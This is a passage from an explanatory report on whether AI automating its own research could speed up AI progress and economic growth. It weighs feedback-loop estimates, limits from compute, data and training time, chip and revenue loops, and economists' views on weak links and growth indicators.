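| 1 | 15% | 12-fold | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 5-fold | 0.84 |

With a gain of 9% per point, the loop would reach the threshold at an r of about 1.8, which is within the range of Ho and Whitfill's central values. If the fourfold gain were accurate, the finding that today's loop is too weak would therefore depend on the true value of r.

But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate, and the gain applies only to people's work. If labour contributes a third of research effort and computing power for experiments contributes the rest, making staff four times as productive makes total effort only about 1.6 times as large. That is 3% per point, so r would have to be above 5 for the loop to reach the threshold. A smaller problem is that the employees were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are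 for Opus 4.8.

The figure of 6.5 comes from how models' scores on the index vary with the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling that computing power would. This assumption might not hold for algorithms that work well only in very large models.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the last four points would each have added 17%, which is above the threshold for an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine economists describe the calibration as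 "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why the two results are compatible

Chan and colleagues' projection is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56 because the two results apply to different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research and that the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Under that assumption, the product of Cunningham and colleagues' second and third terms is exactly 1, so the loop's strength equals r. Today the product is about 0.56, because people still do much of the work and better AI only partly replaces them. With r at 1.4, the loop would have a strength of about 0.8 today and 1.4 after full automation.

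Chan and colleagues accept this account. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' result as evidence that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, and they expect the contribution to get closer with newer systems.

The two papers do differ over r. If it is exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, even full automation would produce steady exponential growth rather than acceleration. The available data can't show whether r is closer to 1 or 1.4. The date of automation also matters, because r must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits. Eth and Davidson conclude that the sooner AI takes over its own research, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

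### What researchers and forecasters expect

Because the measurements are so uncertain, forecasts depend heavily on judgement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research.

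The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see new systems earlier but may also be more inclined to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and many of the 25 who accepted had published on the subject or came through personal recommendations. Participants also heard a definition of an intelligence explosion that mentioned "exponential growth", which doesn't require an r above 1.

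In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave it 8%. A tripling would be a large change but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' projection. The forecasts were made before AI took on most of the coding at companies such as Anthropic, so the same people might give higher numbers now.

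In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, mention a trend that points to a similar date. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, then by mid-2028 AI could handle research projects that take people several months.

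Clark's forecast is about automation, not how fast progress would be afterwards. Someone could agree with his 60% and think r equally likely to be above or below 1 at that point. They would then put the chance of an AI system that could start a self-accelerating loop by the end of 2028 at 30%, before allowing for anything else that might slow the loop.

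## What could hold the AI loop back

If r is above 1, the supply of AI researchers can grow fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. But AI companies also need chips to test ideas and train full-sized models, data to train them on, and time for training runs to finish. Some research tasks may still need people. A shortage of any of these could keep progress from speeding up, however many AI researchers a company runs.

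### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually test a proposed change by training one model with it and another without it. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have less computing power for these tests. The effect on progress would depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

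The table shows the factor by which a laboratory's total research effort grows when its labour increases but its experimental compute does not, assuming the two matter equally.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

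In the bottom row, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, so extra researchers have nothing to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case means for the loop. If σ is above 1, r must still be above 1 for progress to accelerate. If σ is 1, only labour's share of the effort counts, so r would have to be above 3 if that share were one third. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress could then keep speeding up only if ideas got easier to find as the technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

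Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this response, they calculated a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and labor strong substitutes.

They then tried a version in which useful experiments have to grow with the company's largest model. The price of these nearly full-size experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as we would expect if researchers couldn't do without them. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of perfect complements.

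The data are too weak to decide between the two versions, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. This implies that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took about 90% of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10%.

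The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Research effort would then have a ceiling, but if both inputs mattered equally, effort could rise more than 300-fold before reaching it. A σ near zero would hold progress back almost immediately.

In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to manage with fewer chips. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could catch mistakes before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and think harder about which experiments to run. They could also concentrate on prompts and software tools, which take little computing power to test, and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than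 a thousandth of its computing power.

These methods would help a lot if small experiments are informative, but less so in Whitfill and Wu's second version. There, better algorithms improve the largest model as much as the experiments, so the number of experiments at that model's scale stays the same. Prediction from small models gives a one-off gain. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests, but that number then stops growing while the number of AI researchers keeps rising. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

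A randomised trial could settle whether research labour can substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. If teams with more labour but no more compute made much faster progress, the two would be substitutes. Repeating the trial with larger models would show whether useful experiments have to grow as models do. The trial would be expensive, though using AI agents as the extra labour would make it cheaper. A weaker alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

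### Computing power for training

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important algorithmic advances save a different proportion of computing power in small training runs than in large ones. Calculations of r usually assume that the proportion is the same.

Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most single improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made a 7.9-fold difference. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. Including published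 estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test raised the total to only about 76-fold.

Much of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The Transformer had replaced an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early Transformer reduced the computing power needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

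Another 3.7-fold gain came from dividing the training budget better between a larger model and more data. Researchers first worked out that division in 2020, partly from models that were too small, and a 2022 study corrected it. Small experiments can therefore mislead researchers who hope to use them in place of large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and the better division of the budget. Part of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas producing larger gains as training runs grow. If a company trains ever larger models of a single modern design, its algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient every year compared with the LSTM, but don't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

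The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 6,000 times as many. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. Someone might find better settings for large LSTMs, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage.

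If new algorithms continue to help mainly at larger scales, a loop running on a fixed supply of chips could stall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms (A). If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

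Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers could keep improving algorithms with a fixed stock of chips. Developers may have discovered algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If they couldn't add chips, they would look for algorithms that use their existing chips better, as university groups with small budgets already do.

Nobody with the resources of a leading company has tried to improve algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. The gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale in 11 years is discouraging, but the best-funded researchers had little reason to work on small models. A leading company's stock would also be large enough for algorithms that need today's largest training runs. Eth and Davidson accept, however, that returns might fall faster on fixed hardware, because each increase in scale may have given researchers new discoveries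 that were easy to make.

### Data

Language models learn much of what they know from text on the internet. According to a projection cited by Chan and colleagues, the supply of this text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress after 2028. People can write more examples for models to learn from, but they may struggle to write useful ones for systems more capable than they are.

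AI systems can produce their own training data when software can check the results. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the approaches that succeeded. The same method works for much of coding and for some AI research, because an agent can change the training code, run it and measure whether the model learns faster.

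Other work is harder to check. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment with an ambiguous result. No program can reliably tell whether a research question was worth asking, so this method may do little to improve AI's weak judgement.

Experts disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress came from better data, and an opposing argument that algorithms mostly helped models learn more from the same data. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although a tenfold gain has been claimed for one newer dataset. Some of these gains can't be repeated, because a company can filter the worst pages out of its data only once. But it can keep adding new, automatically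 marked practice tasks, which AI can help write.

A shortage of data would probably not stop the loop, because the loop requires only the abilities that improve AI, but it could make the results very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms while abilities that depend on data from the outside world improve slowly. They add that such a system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would ease the shortage for every ability.

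### Tasks that resist automation

AI could also improve some parts of AI development much faster than others. In the earlier two-algorithm example of a growth spurt, the efficiency of the whole system, A, depends on the efficiencies of its parts, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start at 1, improving only the second can at most double A.

As an example of a larger growth spurt, suppose AI can improve the part of a system that uses 90% of its computing power. The first doubling of that part's efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling takes 25% less time than the one before.

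| Doublings of the part AI can improve | Months since the start | Efficiency of the whole system | Monthly growth during the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.8 times | 10% |
| 3 | 14 | 4.7 times | 13% |
| 5 | 18 | 7.8 times | 11% |
| 7 | 21 | 9.3 times | 6% |

For more than a year, this would look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Growth would then slow, even though AI was still improving its part faster and faster, and the total gain could never exceed tenfold. In practice the slowdown would come sooner, because a smaller overall gain would also give AI less help with the next improvement.

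A part can also reach its own limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly, and each 1% of extra speed cost an estimated $2,500 or so. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so it can't show where newer agents would level off.

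People could move to the work that AI can't do. If that work took a tenth of researchers' time and everyone switched to it, ten times as many people would be doing it. With the λ of 0.6 used earlier, they would finish it about four times as fast. This speedup would happen only once, and any further acceleration would require AI to take over the remaining tasks.

Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study which found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion, even if some tasks stay hard to automate. AI might automate research that quickly. But Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

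### The length of a training run

A new full-sized model can't help with research until its developers have trained it, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If each generation takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four a year. By Ord's theorem, a fixed minimum training time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but four generations that each doubled efficiency would still produce a 16-fold gain in a year.

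Companies could shorten training runs. Three months is a compromise between the cost of chips and the value of finishing early, not a physical minimum. If progress became very fast, a model that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished, so companies would have more reason to choose a shorter run.

Better algorithms would let AI companies shorten training runs while giving up less capability. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If every generation brought the same gain and the company split it the same way, the runs would last 60 days, 20 days, about 7 days and so on, and the infinite series would take 90 days in total.

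A 30-fold gain in every generation is a demanding assumption, especially when developers have less time to achieve it each generation. If efficiency triples each year, cutting a training run from three months to one without losing capability would use up a whole year of progress. If research went ten times as fast, the same gain would take about five weeks. Shorter runs are therefore plausible once progress has sped up, but they can do little to start the acceleration. Developers also need time to run experiments and test the finished model.

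Companies can avoid full training runs for a while by continuing to improve one model. They can give it extra training on particular skills, connect it to better tools or change how it divides up a task. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised a model's performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would. But an improvement in one area may not carry over to others, and a new basic design will usually still require training a new model from scratch.

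Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software-driven explosion rather than prevent it. This conclusion is plausible for an acceleration through a few orders of magnitude, but there is no direct evidence of how short full training runs can become.

### Which limits matter most

The table ranks the limits by how strong the evidence is that each would hold back a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

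| Limit | Evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly strong for advances up to 2023, though it rests on extrapolation from small models | Could stop the acceleration |
| Data | Fairly strong for internet text, weak for work that software can check | Would delay AI research, but could stop progress in some other fields |
| Experimental compute | Contradictory estimates from four companies | Could stop the acceleration if useful experiments must grow with the largest models |
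| Tasks that resist automation | Simple arithmetic and a small experiment | Would stop the acceleration until AI could do those tasks |
| Training time | Long runs today, but no direct evidence that they must stay long | Would delay the acceleration |

Limited computing power is the most serious obstacle, because it could hold the loop back even if AI could do every research task. The evidence isn't strong enough to say that it would, since nobody knows how well thousands of AI researchers could make do with a fixed stock of chips. A company that could keep adding chips would be less constrained, but it would then depend on how quickly factories could make them.

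## From faster AI research to faster technology and growth

AI could ease AI companies' shortage of computing power by designing better chips, running the factories that make them and earning the money to pay for them. Faster AI research could also speed up progress in medicine, energy and the rest of the economy, but those fields can advance only as quickly as they can use the results.

### Loops that run through chips and factories

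Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories.

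The table gives rough estimates for each loop once AI does all the work in it. Effective compute combines computing power and software efficiency.

| Loop | Main delay in each turn | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about three months) | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing new chips (many months) | 65% | A millionfold |
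| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 100,000-fold |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three, ignoring regulation and conflict. Chip technology favours acceleration more than software does because its r has been much higher, about 5. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That would give steady exponential growth, so even a small improvement in robot design would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

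The estimates of room for growth are more speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI as able as a top human expert will take about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn. Closing that gap would account for five of the twelve factors of ten for software, and the other seven are a guess about how far software could surpass the brain. The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any learning began, so even the first five may be hard to achieve.

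These limits are so distant that delays would probably matter more at first. A better chip design has little effect until factories have made many of the new chips. But Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, chips installed in the past seven months supply about half the total, so a new design could make a large difference within a year of reaching production. If companies stopped adding factories, new designs would take much longer to spread.

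Forethought considers three paths plausible. In one, feedback from software and chip design is too weak to cause acceleration by itself, so growth stays near its 2020–2024 pace until the loop includes robots and factories. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows down, like the growth spurts described earlier, but the feedback loops through chips later restart the acceleration. On the fastest path, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips much more quickly.

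Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double as often as every day or so. It points to fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, within days. It acknowledges that the comparison is limited because a fly's brain can't run the variety of programs that a computer chip can.

### Revenue that buys more computing power

An AI company can expand its computing power without waiting for robots. A more capable model attracts more paying customers, and the company can spend the extra revenue on chips to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening, and say it could accelerate AI progress even if the wider economy barely changed.

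This money loop adds to the research loop, whose strength they roughly estimate at about 0.56. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.8%, the company increases its training compute in proportion, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.5%. The money loop's strength is then 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5), which brings the total to 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. If revenue also paid for enough extra experiments and AI researchers to add another 0.1, the total would reach 1.06 and AI progress would accelerate.

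The elasticities of 0.8 and 0.5 are invented. Cunningham and colleagues list five quantities that somebody would have to measure before including the money loop in a real estimate. One is how strongly economic output responds to AI capability.

The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more chips without raising their price. That is reasonable for one company, but if every AI company expanded at once, they would bid up the price of chips. Some of their extra revenue would then go to paying chipmakers higher prices, until the chipmakers had built more factories.

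### Sectors that accelerate together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in a model of the whole economy. Advances in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

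Two sectors can accelerate together even when neither could alone, as a simplified example shows. Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.7, but only a tenth of the tasks in chip research, where r is 5. Better software lets each chip run more AI researchers, and better chips let more of them run on the same software.

| Sector | Share of research tasks AI does | r | Doublings of AI labour that each doubling supports |
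|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | | | 1.2 |

When the supply of AI labour doubles, research effort on software also doubles, which supports 0.7 of a doubling of software performance. Research effort on chips rises by only 7%, because AI does a tenth of the tasks (2^0.1 is about 1.07), but returns in chip research are so high that this supports half a doubling of chip performance. With either sector alone, growth would slow down, because each doubling of AI labour would support less than one more. Together the two sectors support 1.2 doublings, so growth speeds up.

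In their full model, Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth would become explosive if AI did 13% of tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double steady growth. The threshold is low partly because the economy already has a loop in which machines help produce the output that pays for more machines. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods and services. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years.

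These results depend on the assumption that abundant AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. In the two-sector example, AI labour's elasticity in chip research stays at 0.1 no matter how much AI labour grows. If the tasks were complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour would cut the 0.1 to about 0.01. The two sectors together would then support fewer than 0.8 doublings, and growth would slow.

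Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

### Fast progress where computers can check the work

A narrow acceleration would speed up AI research without speeding up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities "broad" if they raise economic output. Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them.

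Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and raises broad abilities by 10%. Each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, but the improvement in broad abilities is a fifth smaller. The second doubling takes 5.2 months and adds 8%, and the third takes 4.5 months and adds 6.4%. Algorithms keep improving faster, but broad abilities improve more and more slowly, and their total gain never exceeds about 63%.

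Mathematics is a natural field for AI to advance in quickly. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the collection includes a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI cautions that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

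This is much more mathematics than a person could write in the same time, and the Lean proofs make errors in reasoning unlikely. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement expresses the intended claim and decide whether the result is interesting. Most new mathematics also takes a long time to affect technology, if it ever does.

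Credit for discoveries is harder to assign in biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude may have contributed a useful final step after years of human work. The case would then be poor evidence that AI can replace that work.

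Software development shows a similar gap between activity and results, even though computers can check much of the work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Taken at face value, the first two figures imply that each 1% increase in coding activity led to about 0.25% more releases. Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build and whether it is ready to release. More releases also don't create more users, and the existing users have limited time.

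Progress in mathematics and coding, where results are easy to check, will probably make technology as a whole seem to be advancing faster than it is until that progress spreads to other work.

### Trials, construction and permits

In medicine, an AI system might find a promising drug in days, but testing it still takes years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2021), an industry group, found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trials to approval in the United States, and that only 7.9% of drugs entering those trials were approved. If finding a drug and testing it on animals takes four years, AI that made this stage instant would shorten the whole process from 14.5 years to 10.5.

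AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. If twice as many succeeded, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though each trial would take just as long.

Some of the waiting is avoidable. In December 2020, American regulators authorised the first covid-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials and prepared to manufacture vaccines before knowing whether they worked. Governments paid for much of this because the need was urgent. The trials also got results quickly because the disease was so common. A trial of a drug meant to slow ageing couldn't finish so soon, because researchers would have to wait for the participants to age.

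Energy projects face different delays. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took almost five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took more than ten years to build. AI might design a cheaper reactor or speed up the studies that grid operators require, but crews would still have to pour concrete and regulators would still have to inspect it. These delays would also slow the AI loop, because more chips need more electricity.

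### Weak links and economic growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) brought Good's argument into the economics of growth. In their simplest model, as Davidson and colleagues explain, growth fades if returns diminish and explodes if they increase. The three economists also considered an economy made up of many tasks. AI could in principle produce explosive growth by generating all new ideas, but according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they concluded that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth down.

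Charles Jones has since developed this point, using the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the output of everything else. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can do enormous calculations in an instant, but people still decide which ones are worth doing.

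The table shows how much total output would rise if the economy suddenly had unlimited output from some tasks. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and that nobody changes jobs. A task's share is the fraction of the economy's income that went to it before the change.

| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
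| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If nothing else changed, unlimited software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of its output. The gain would be larger in practice, because programmers would move to other work and better software would help people invent things. But the largest increases come only when few weak links remain.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested the idea against American history. They estimated that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more kinds of work.

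They then simulated a model in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, compared with the average of about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive and incomes reach infinity around 2060. In both cases, growth speeds up for at least 50 years or until the explosion. The explosion comes only when AI takes over the last weak links.

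The wide gap between the two simulations shows how much the forecast depends on the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, an approach they describe as a "heroic measurement". Historical rates of automation may also be a poor guide if AI can learn new tasks much faster than engineers could build machines for them.

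*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over growth to weak links, which many economists regard as a serious constraint. Near-term forecasts are correspondingly low. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Even at the higher rate, the economy would be only about 7% more productive after ten years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also reads Jones as expecting small near-term effects on growth, but stresses that he expects AI itself to keep improving very quickly.

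Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will eventually accelerate growth. He also warns that, because of weak links, the dangers of AI might come sooner than its benefits. Breaking one essential link can do great damage, but improving one achieves little.

### Automating research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that economists and AI companies focus too much on research. In official US statistics, spending on research accounts for only a small part of productivity growth. The United States spends about 3.5% of its income on research and development, while roughly 60% of income goes to workers. At least at first, AI that could do most ordinary jobs would therefore raise output much more than AI that could do only research.

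They also argued that fully automating research would require almost every ability that other jobs require, such as using equipment and managing long projects. By the time AI could do all research, it could already do much of the ordinary work in the economy.

The argument about abilities is strong for medicine and engineering, which need laboratories and prototypes, but weaker for AI research, which happens mostly on computers and which AI companies are already automating faster than most other work. The statistics may also understate the value of research, because a discovery can benefit people for decades and far beyond the company that paid for it. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating ordinary work raises output directly, but automating chip research matters far more for whether growth keeps speeding up. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about where most of the early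 gains will come from, even if research matters more in the long run.

### What an acceleration would look like in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to use economic statistics to detect an approaching explosion in growth. He argued that whether one occurs depends mainly on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and materials. If it can do so easily, productivity growth should speed up, and the share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100% as machines replace workers. Prices of capital goods, such as computers and machinery, should also fall faster and faster.

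Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Futurism reported that the early version of his paper found the pattern expected of an approaching singularity in only two of seven indicators. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down. Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a discussion site, takes his results to rule out a singularity before 2100.

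Nordhaus's data come from before AI agents did much work, so they can't be used to judge whether recent progress has changed the trend. His tests would also be slow to detect an acceleration that began inside AI companies. If AI research became ten times as fast tomorrow, national productivity would not change until other businesses adopted the results.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his indicators and adds others, including inflation-adjusted interest rates on safe loans. These rates could give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. Anyone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. But rates also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing, and investors could fail to foresee a growth explosion.

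## What a world in which AI does AI research would look like

Economic statistics could be slow to show an acceleration, so several writers have tried to describe what living through one would be like. Some expect AI to bring decades of change in a few years. Others expect it to change society about as slowly as electricity did, because people and institutions need time to adapt.

### A century of change in ten years

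In the fast world, AI does nearly all AI research, r stays above 1, and a single developer runs the equivalent of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues expect that this workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes the early stages, in which each leading laboratory's effective workforce grows from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

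The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument to all of science in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Even fast growth in AI research adds little to the total while AI's share is small. If AI starts by doing 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold each year while the human contribution stays the same, total research effort rises by 9% in the first year, 82% in the second and 450% in the third.

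MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. Astronauts reach the Moon in 1929, less than four years after the first non-stop flight across the Pacific. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had needed to decide within 24 hours.

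People in this world would not think or learn ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare these people's situation to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They accept that fields dependent on slow experiments would speed up less. Their forecast therefore assumes that a shortage of thinking, rather than of experiments, holds back most research today.

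### Change at the speed of institutions

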